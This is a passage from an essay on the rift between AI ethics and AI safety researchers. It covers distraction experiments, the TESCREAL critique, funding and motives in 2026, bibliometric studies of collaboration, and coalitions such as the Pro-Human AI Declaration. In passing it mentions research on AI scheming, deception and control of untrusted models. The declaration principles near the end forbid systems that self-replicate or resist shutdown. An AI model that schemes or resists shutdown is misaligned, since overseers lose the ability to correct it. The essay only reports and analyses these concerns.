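| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

Only the drop in perceived impact fits the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger experiment. The headlines about existential risk did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

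This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of news coverage. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a ten, so the ratings didn't force them to choose. The first two experiments did ask people to rank outcomes, but the conclusion about distraction rests on the ratings. A legislature has limited days and a foundation has a limited budget, so either could neglect bias even if everyone involved considered it serious. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, likewise takes the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

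Swoboda and colleagues examine those questions most thoroughly and find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in dangerous industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, which a company that wanted the public to be afraid would have had little reason to do. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also cite Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that web searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown.

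Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. A field's funding can grow while its share of the total shrinks, and a bill that fails still takes up a legislature's time. Swoboda and colleagues defend the focus on existential risk at the British government's 2023 summit by comparing it to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of air pollution, but the critics were worried about the power to decide what a summit is about. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had already pointed to real funding decisions, such as Britain's taskforce on advanced models. But nobody has shown that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labour, and without that comparison neither side can settle the question.

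Swoboda and colleagues concede some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend heavily on cleaning its training data, while one worried about existential risk might consider that useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the March letter. Suspicious readers will notice this, but anyone can check the vetoes and budgets without trusting the institute.

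### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru objected to more than the safety movement's effect on funding. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published before the letters, Gebru (2022) described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence. She wrote that its ideology was driving a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

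She and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, then traced the ideology's origins. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will let people surpass current human limits, and longtermism gives great weight to the far future. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the pair coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on present-day eugenics. They wanted to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can, had become a dominant goal of the field. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about their paper, opens with the same question.

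Gebru and Torres argue that much of the case for building AGI is rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps developers evade accountability.

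The historical link has some basis. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and Huxley's beliefs have no bearing on whether an AI system might escape its developers' control. The history also does not show what people in these movements think today. Showing that discriminatory attitudes are widespread among them would require evidence about many of them.

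Another reply is that the acronym groups together people who oppose each other. Gebru and Torres have identified both Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen with TESCREAL. Yudkowsky thinks AGI would probably kill everyone and wants to halt the research indefinitely, while Andreessen wants to speed it up. A defender of the label can say that both men treat superhuman AI as the central fact about the future, and that this assumption leaves out the people whom present systems harm. That is a fair description of a common outlook, but it is much less useful for predicting what somebody will campaign for.

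Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and to stop trying to build a system that supposedly knows everything. The catastrophic-risk researchers who want a halt could support nearly all of that. But Gebru and Torres also trace those researchers' worries to eugenics, which makes it hard for the researchers to talk with them and even harder for Gebru and Torres to want that conversation.

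Anyone can test the charge about accountability without relying on this history, by checking whether a company's safety commitments restrict what it releases and whether outsiders can enforce them.

### Money and careers

Ahmed and co-authors studied the safety movement as sociologists might, looking at how its members produce and spread knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to devote a career to reducing the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building large language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the community's forums in the evenings. Critics find that career path hard to forgive because fear of AI has led people to work for the companies that build it.

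Money helped the effective altruist and longtermist community gain influence. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through the FTX Future Fund, which supported organisations, research and media. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt later that year, but Ahmed and co-authors found the community "still going strong". They argue that its members' positions across industry, universities and policy organisations keep giving it a voice in world debate. There is also some financial evidence for Gebru's charge about the race, since Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder associated with effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

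*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* raises another worry based on the study, that close networks and shared jargon may produce a monoculture in which a small group has outsized influence over policy. Some insiders had reason to agree. In 2021, two researchers who published a critique of methods in existential-risk research reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and said that people had argued about whether the movement's donors would stop supporting them.

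These facts justify caution about consensus within the movement, because people who depend on the same few donors may hesitate to disagree. They don't show that the consensus is wrong. Ahmed and co-authors chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study cannot show whether AI ethics is any more independent. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, both worked at Google. Meredith Whittaker complained about corporate influence on academic AI research in general.

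The suspicion grew with Anthropic's plans to go public. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company basically an effective altruist organisation and predicts that the share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), people consider Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now denies any link. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains instead that a movement supposedly devoted to distant strangers increasingly gives its money to its own members. If that is right, it would bother donors who care about malaria as much as it bothers critics of AI companies.

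### Complaints from the other side

Many catastrophic-risk researchers, in turn, thought that AI ethics scholars refused to see how quickly the technology was improving. Some people had used *Stochastic Parrots* as a reason to expect little from language models, and the phrase has held up poorly as a forecast. The paper's other concerns, such as biased training data and the cost of large models, do not depend on that forecast, and they arguably matter more when the models work well and more people use them.

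Part of this dispute is about evidence. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes feeling like a visitor at somebody else's church at a conference on the dangers of AGI, though the people were friendly. Salvaggio prefers to judge systems by their technical capabilities and real uses rather than by what people imagine they might someday do. This standard is sensible for deciding whether a hospital should buy a product, but it works less well for a technology that changes every few months. A researcher who waits for a capability to exist before considering its dangers will always start late.

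Critics often compared concern about existential risk to religion, which annoyed people. The Washington Post quoted critics who said claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". Torres calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. A safety researcher who has spent years on a technical problem will hear this as a refusal to read the work. The insult also discourages more useful criticism, such as questions about probability estimates, because people accused of belonging to a cult seldom stay to discuss it.

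In online discussions in 2023, some effective altruists thought cooperation was worth offering but doubted that it would win over the harshest critics. One was pessimistic because he thought some prominent critics believed that effective altruists were fascists who lied whenever it suited them. Another participant could recall hostility only from ethics towards safety, but admitted to having a biased sample. Others disagreed. One replied that the most committed safety people would always see work on bias as a trivial waste of time, and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were not existentially serious gives that claim some support. Another said that people from AI safety had worked closely with the companies that built large models and had far more influence over them than AI ethics researchers ever had, so ethics researchers saw their own criticism as a late and fairly mild response,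 even though it seemed like unprovoked abuse to safety people.

Both groups were also judging each other by a few loud people. Posts by prominent critics are weak evidence of what most people at FAccT think, or of how often papers in the two fields attack each other. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, holds a view that the loudest exchanges leave out and that a catastrophic-risk researcher could dispute without feeling slandered. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that AlgorithmWatch takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. It objects to debates in which extreme optimists and pessimists set the terms, and argues that abstractions about AGI get in the way of holding anyone accountable.

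### The dispute over motives in 2026

In September 2026 much louder warnings came from inside the AI companies, as *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later Amodei published an essay asking laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI. Franzen was more worried about some people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI killing everyone.

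Critics of the industry suspected that warnings of extinction served companies' commercial interests. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry imposed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for years, answered such charges in October. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) distinguishes three motives that people attribute to the companies: making the product sound powerful, drawing attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and persuading governments to ban all but a few well-connected firms.

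Alexander's case rests partly on the views of people who have no AI product to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Some people who left the companies risked a great deal to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as experts with no tie to a major AI company. This is misleading for Hinton, who worked at Google until 2023.

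Alexander also looks at what company leaders said before they ran companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories under an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

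That is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says. Alexander adds that these would be incredibly dumb corporate plots, and Swoboda and colleagues give a reason to agree, since a company that frightens the public is likely to get more regulation. But the story about Hedley also helps the critics. By Alexander's account, a faction that cared about safety usually lost to one that cared about business. Amodei later ran a company that competes in the race he had feared. We can't infer from his sincerity whose interests Anthropic serves, and critics who focus on incentives can make their case without claiming that he is lying.

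The weaker charges do assume deception, and the survey and the resignations are strong evidence against them. A more careful charge is that companies hire, promote and publicise people whose sincere beliefs suit the business. A company raising money to build AGI benefits from the belief that AGI is coming soon and must be in responsible hands. Coxon's belief did not suit Anthropic, and he left. Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out this kind of selection, though selection cannot explain why academics outside the companies are so worried.

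Other critics no longer argue over whether the danger is real or a sales pitch. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the executives' warnings may be self-serving but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* takes the companies at their word and asks why private firms should have such power.

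Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputes the extinction claims on other grounds. In a WIRED article on 10 November, according to the summary on the institute's *Press* page, she distinguished real concerns about AI safety from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to risk assessment as an established field with its own standards and methods. Engineers who certify aircraft or power stations define what a system is for, list the ways it can fail, and ask its maker to show that each failure is sufficiently rare or harmless. The extinction estimate of "greater than 10% within a decade" does not come from such a procedure. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports a similar view among security experts, who think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

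Khlaaf's standard is good, but it is demanding for both sides. An engineer cannot certify a general-purpose model in the usual way, because nobody has defined what it is for. A catastrophic-risk researcher might answer that missing failure data is no evidence of safety when the feared failure could happen only once. But safety engineering normally puts the burden of proof on the maker, so a company that cannot show its system is safe should not be allowed to run it. Under that rule, Khlaaf and Coxon could oppose the same release, Khlaaf because the company had not provided the required safety evidence and Coxon because he thought the system might kill everyone.

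Their side of the argument also has unexpected supporters. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom much as Khlaaf does, though he is no ally of AI Now on most subjects. By November, people who want to stop superhuman AI were also complaining about effective altruism's money. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. AI Frontiers, which published Williams's essay, also ran one by Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 extinction statement. Hendrycks, who fears extinction himself, backed part of what Gebru and Torres had said about the movement's philosophy by warning that utilitarians at AI companies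 might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines.

### Looking for the interests behind a claim

A structural outlook may have worsened some of this distrust. People who take it learn to ask who gains from an arrangement and what pressures keep it going, and they can ask the same about an argument. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous, a scholar of corporate power thinks of investors and regulators. Catastrophic-risk researchers also reasoned this way; in the 2023 discussions, one attributed some philosophers' hostility to competition for funding and status.

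The structural perspective, applied strictly, should reduce personal hostility. If anyone in a chief executive's position would do much the same, there is little point in deciding whether a particular one is a hypocrite. Words like "cult" and "fascist" are about character, so structural thinking does not explain their use.

Suspicion does more damage when people treat an interest as a refutation. An interest can explain why a claim spreads and is a good reason to check it, but someone still has to do the checking. Otherwise no warning can count as evidence, because people can dismiss an employee's warning as marketing, a former employee's as ideology, and a professor's as a bid for grants. By late 2026 anyone could raise the same suspicion. The Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting "doom". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*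 (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics of the administration called that attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

Some claims about interests can be tested. If fear of extinction came mainly from company salaries, academics without them should be much calmer, but Alexander's survey found that they are not. If that fear made the public indifferent to present harms, people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments should have cared less about those harms after reading headlines about extinction, but they did not. Nobody has done comparable work on the accusations against companies and foundations. A researcher could compare what a company warns about in public with what it lobbies for in private, or track a foundation's grants to see whether new money for catastrophic risk replaced money for anything else.

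*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests a more modest remedy for insularity, a code under which safety researchers would share their materials publicly and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge the results. AI ethics researchers could check such work, and publish their own under the same rules, without first deciding whether safety researchers are honest.

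## How much do the two fields cite and work with each other?

Most people who publish on AI ethics or AI safety took no part in the public quarrels of 2023 and 2026, so their papers are a better guide to whether the two fields work together. Since late 2025, several teams have analysed thousands of these papers.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller published the first large measurement of the gap in December 2025. They started with all 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure machine learning. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard any that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each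 paper's score is the safety share of its keyword matches, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. An author's score combines the scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked each pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They measured homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, and found that 83.1% of links joined two authors from the same field. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

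Homophily can be high just because one field is much larger than the other. If nearly everyone worked on safety, for example, nearly every link would join two safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared the real network with two null models, which are artificial networks where a person's field has no effect on who they work with. In one, they kept all the links and shuffled the field labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who those co-authors were. They generated 1,000 versions of each, and homophily in the real network was far higher than chance would explain.

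The separation is real, but the paper probably misdescribes the 83.1% figure. Roytburg and Miller present it as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on one field, but about half of the linked authors are "mixed", with keywords from both lists. Their own definitions also rule out this description. Someone who has written only pure safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers, so every link between the fields must involve a mixed author. The paper's three percentages fit together almost perfectly if there are only two groups. With 277 links inside safety and 214 inside ethics for every 100 between them, the shares come out at 73.5%, 68.2% and 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller therefore almost certainly counted each mixed author in the field they leaned towards. If so, the figure shows that authors mostly write with others who lean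 the same way, which is a weaker but believable finding.

Some of the homophily also comes from how authors are labelled. Co-authors get their labels partly from the paper that links them, so writing a safety paper together shifts both their labels towards safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. A stricter test would label each author using only their other papers.

The study's other main result is that collaboration between the fields depends on very few people. Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but they measured this for authors, not papers. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these chains. With randomly shuffled labels, however, the figure was still 86.4%. Any two halves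 of this network would depend on much the same prolific people, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Better evidence that these people matter is that removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%.

They also measured distance. The table shows what share of author pairs a chain of co-authorships can join within a given number of steps.

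| Steps | Safety to safety | Ethics to ethics | Safety to ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were shuffled at random, 21.5% of safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps of each other. The actual share is lower, so the fields are further apart than chance predicts. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. AI ethics is scattered, perhaps because it draws on law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science. Some of the apparent gap may exist because AI safety is one fairly dense community and AI ethics is a loose collection of small ones.

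### Whose work the conferences contain

Keywords are a crude way to sort researchers. The safety list includes "interpretability", "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "AI governance" and "AI regulation", so a catastrophic-risk researcher who writes about regulation counts towards ethics. Terms for structural risk are also split between the lists, with "AI arms race" under safety and "power asymmetry" under ethics. On 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers and agreed closely with two human annotators about which to keep, but papers were assigned to a side by keywords alone.

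Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't been peer reviewed and the same work may appear again at a conference. This rule makes sense for most of computer science, but catastrophic-risk researchers often publish their work as preprints or forum posts.

A second analysis gives an idea of how many of them the conference record misses. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. It defined safety narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and preventing catastrophe. Even so, 72% of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 were about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Another 21 dealt with policy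 and governance, and six with strategy and forecasting.

The people whom a structural account was supposed to bring together with AI ethics are therefore almost absent from these conferences. A co-authorship network built from the proceedings consists mostly of engineers, thousands of them, who study how language models work and how to break them. It provides little evidence about whether someone like Allan Dafoe or David Krueger works with AI ethics scholars.

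Silva and Oduro also show that sharing a venue doesn't bring the fields together. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics, at 6.0%. Almost all the safety papers (97.1%) appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, but so did about two-thirds of the ethics papers. The two fields present at the same conferences and use different evidence there:

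| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| examine a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Eight of the safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro, citing Gebru and Torres on eugenics, attribute this to the safety movement's idea of whose lives count as humanity. Silva and Oduro's counts can't establish that cause because, as they acknowledge, their definitions put most work on social bias in the ethics class. Abstracts about the inside of a neural network also seldom mention any group of people.

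Several papers framed and published as ethics research report that safety measures themselves do harm, for example when filters for toxic language penalise speakers of African American English. A safety team that builds such a filter has a practical reason to read these papers.

### How papers treat the other field

Co-authorship doesn't capture contact between researchers who read, cite and argue with each other but would never write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they considered them a noisy signal. *What holds AI safety together*, a separate study of collaboration within AI safety, used co-authorship for a similar reason, since a citation may be praise or an attack.

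Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh got around this by looking at what papers say about the other field. In the version of their study from October 2026, they scored 3,555 papers on two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper takes up the other field's positions or the tensions between the two. A citation in passing scores 2, and a paper needs to make the other field's arguments a major thread to score 3. Integration is how far a paper brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Combining the two scales gives four modes:

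- Disengagement is low on both scales.
- Radical confrontation is high on engagement and low on integration, as in a polemic against the other field.
- Compartmentalised coexistence is the reverse. These papers use concerns from both fields without discussing the tensions between them.
- Critical bridging is high on both scales. It means working on shared problems while stating the remaining disagreements openly.

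Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers. The other 163 divide as follows.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The 95.4% figure makes the divide look worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the language model that scored the papers to give no credit for a shared topic, so an ethics paper about alignment gets the lowest score unless it addresses safety as a field. Most scientific papers would score badly on such a test. A paper on fairer credit scoring, for example, has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The disengaged papers still share subjects with the other field. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by the risks and remedies they covered, 28% of the categories for disengaged safety papers came from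 the ethics list, and 17% of those for disengaged ethics papers came from the safety list.

A person checked the model's scores on 272 papers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration. By the usual conventions that is substantial agreement, but modest errors could still distort the exact counts, especially for the rare modes. If the model had misclassified 2% of the disengaged papers, that would be 68 papers, more than the whole critical bridging group. Errors of that size would not change the broad result.

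More than half of the 47 ethics papers that engage directly with safety are confrontational, compared with only six of the 44 safety papers that engage with ethics. This fits the complaint that safety researchers were closer to the companies and had more influence, since the side with more influence has less to gain from a fight. A safety researcher who looks for AI ethics papers about safety will therefore mostly find hostile ones, and may conclude that the whole field is hostile, when nearly all of it has ignored safety.

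Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety" because they found it unclear how it differs from ordinary safety research. Most of the joint agendas since 2023 have used that label, so the count of papers bridging the two fields is probably too low and omits the researchers who have tried hardest to connect them.

### What the engaged papers discuss

The two fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment and AI governance. Papers that engage with the other field rarely cover engineering topics such as robustness. They mention discrimination as a risk more often than other papers do, but contribute fairness methods less often. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern is the same in all three modes.

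Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read the 163 papers, list the risks and remedies they discuss, and group these into 15 themes. Nobody checked this analysis against independent human coding, so small differences between the themes deserve little weight.

About 44% of bridging papers and 44% of confrontational papers discuss how to frame catastrophe and how much priority to give it. Race incentives appear in about 14 to 16% of the papers in each mode, or roughly two dozen papers altogether. These papers largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. They disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make credible, enforceable promises to cooperate.

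This is a small area of agreement on structure, and few papers use it. Papers that engage with the other field are about three times as likely to discuss how to frame catastrophe as to discuss the competition that might cause it. The coding covered only these papers, so race dynamics may be a common subject in papers that ignore the other field.

Public oversight is a theme in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but only one of the 21 from ethics. It is also a theme in seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. Ethics scholars have worked on audits for years, so lack of interest can't explain why it is so rare in their bridging papers. Those who care most about enforceable authority over companies may tend to see the safety field as part of what they want authority over. The numbers are small enough that a few papers either way would change this pattern.

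Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five opportunities for joint work. Two are mostly technical:

- The fields could develop a joint account of what evaluations prove. About three-quarters of the engaged papers from each field already ask this. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that a test meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true may be detecting something simpler, such as the word "not".
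- They could map how safeguards interfere with each other and who bears the cost. The toxicity filters are one example. Another is a proof that making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either one alone.

The other three have more to do with structure. One is open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse them, while ethics researchers worry about who controls AI and who can afford it if companies keep their models closed. This is a direct conflict about concentrated power, and a paper that addresses only one of these worries will not settle it. Another is the collective behaviour of many AI systems, each of which may be safe by itself. Only six of the 163 papers discuss this, although the problem has the same form as Iris Marion Young's example of the housing market, where acceptable individual conduct adds up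 to harm.

The last is to bring public oversight to the race between AI companies. A company that submits to a demanding audit while its rivals don't may lose ground, so the audit has to bind every company, and the auditor has to be independent of them. Each field has expertise the other needs, and neither has to accept the other's forecast to work on this. Catastrophic-risk researchers have thought about how to make rules credible among competitors, while ethics researchers have more experience of auditing real systems and of how companies avoid audits.

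The two fields' language appears to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the two collections year by year. The collections have grown more similar, mostly because safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write, which would make their prose more alike without changing their views.

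### Why researchers stay apart

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to find out why so little of this research involves human participants. They grouped people by type of work (technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative) because many don't fit the division into two fields. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area.

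All these groups valued research with human participants more than they practised it. Technical researchers had the weakest preference for it over benchmarks and other methods without participants, and they collaborated across disciplines less than the other groups.

The survey also asked people to rate four risks, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. The groups largely agreed on how serious these were and differed only on timing, with governance researchers expecting the risks sooner than the others did. This is much less disagreement than the argument over distraction would suggest. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose attendees are probably the least divided members of both fields.

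Interviewees described ordinary obstacles. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had lost the grant for a study of human–AI interaction that would have cost about $300,000. Some doctoral students had supervisors who opposed research with human subjects. One student planned to work on social questions while making the thesis look like a normal AI thesis. Others couldn't find the right collaborators. Even at the joint conference, one participant thought the safety groups had the "money and presence", and another said the attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

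These accounts describe incentives that would affect almost anybody in the same job. A student who wants to publish quickly has good reason to choose a benchmark over a year of fieldwork with a social scientist, whatever they think of AI ethics. If these incentives explain much of the separation, workshops on mutual understanding will change little, and grants for joint fieldwork might do more. We can't estimate from the survey how much they explain, because few committed opponents of collaboration were likely to take part.

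### Contact that leaves no joint paper

None of these studies can show whether a structural framing brought anyone together. Roytburg and Miller's collection begins in 2020, a year after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, so it has no earlier period for comparison. That article also may not have influenced a later paper about race incentives, since economists and arms-control scholars had studied such competition long before. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would compare researchers who cited the structural literature with similar colleagues who did not, to see which group later worked more with the other field.

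Informal contact is just as hard to see. Someone may change a research plan after a workshop conversation and never cite the person who prompted the change. Reviewing each other's papers, sharing data and hiring from the other field also rarely show up in a co-authorship network.

The biggest gap in these networks is policy work. People who draft bills, brief legislators or organise campaigns often publish nothing at machine-learning conferences. An AI ethics institute and a group that fears human extinction could both testify for the same audit law and still have no link in these networks.

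## Did shared concern about corporate power produce political alliances?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws, which gave people with very different worries about AI the same thing to oppose. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into a budget bill. The ban's supporters in the technology industry wanted one national set of rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

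Kate Gage's *AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI from the Higher Ground Institute, calls the winning side a horseshoe coalition, meaning an alliance of the far left and far right. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders opposed the ban, as did the Republicans Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marjorie Taylor Greene, and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the amendment, and more than 290 state legislators had already objected to the ban.

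These people needed to agree only that states should remain free to legislate. That suited those who wanted rules for the most advanced models, to protect Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, or to keep children away from chatbots. This is a good example of the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas had recommended. Encode, a campaign group close to AI safety, worked against federal bans on state AI laws and also worked on two state laws about advanced models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

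The vote makes the coalition look bigger than it was, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. A coalition like this is also less useful against a president. After a separate attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue the states.

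Getting such a mixed group to support something is harder. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 open letter had angered AI ethics researchers, tried in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement was 30 words long, according to Particle.news' *Hundreds Sign Cross-Spectrum Call to Prohibit Superintelligent AI Development*, and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it.

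The alliance was about loss of control, and the statement didn't mention companies, profit or concentrated power. Someone who objects to a few executives deciding everyone's future could have signed because of the condition about public support, but signatories didn't have to share that objection.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's next text dealt directly with power. In January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans hotel at the institute's invitation. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) says that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The attendees included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressives who had once drafted Sanders to run for president, and commentators from Trump's MAGA movement.

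They ratified a text that participants in earlier workshops had drafted, according to the 4 March press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The text contains 33 principles under five headings. The table paraphrases the first two headings, on loss of control and on power.

| Keeping humans in charge | Avoiding concentration of power |
|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and imperil entrepreneurship |
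| Require a way to shut powerful systems down promptly | Share the benefits of AI broadly |
| Forbid designs that can self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | Give AI companies no bailouts and no exemptions from oversight |
| Review highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, with power to forbid them | Require democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society |
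| Make companies describe their systems' abilities honestly | Solve real problems and create authentic value |
| Keep people in control of AI and able to override it (two principles) | Do not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future |

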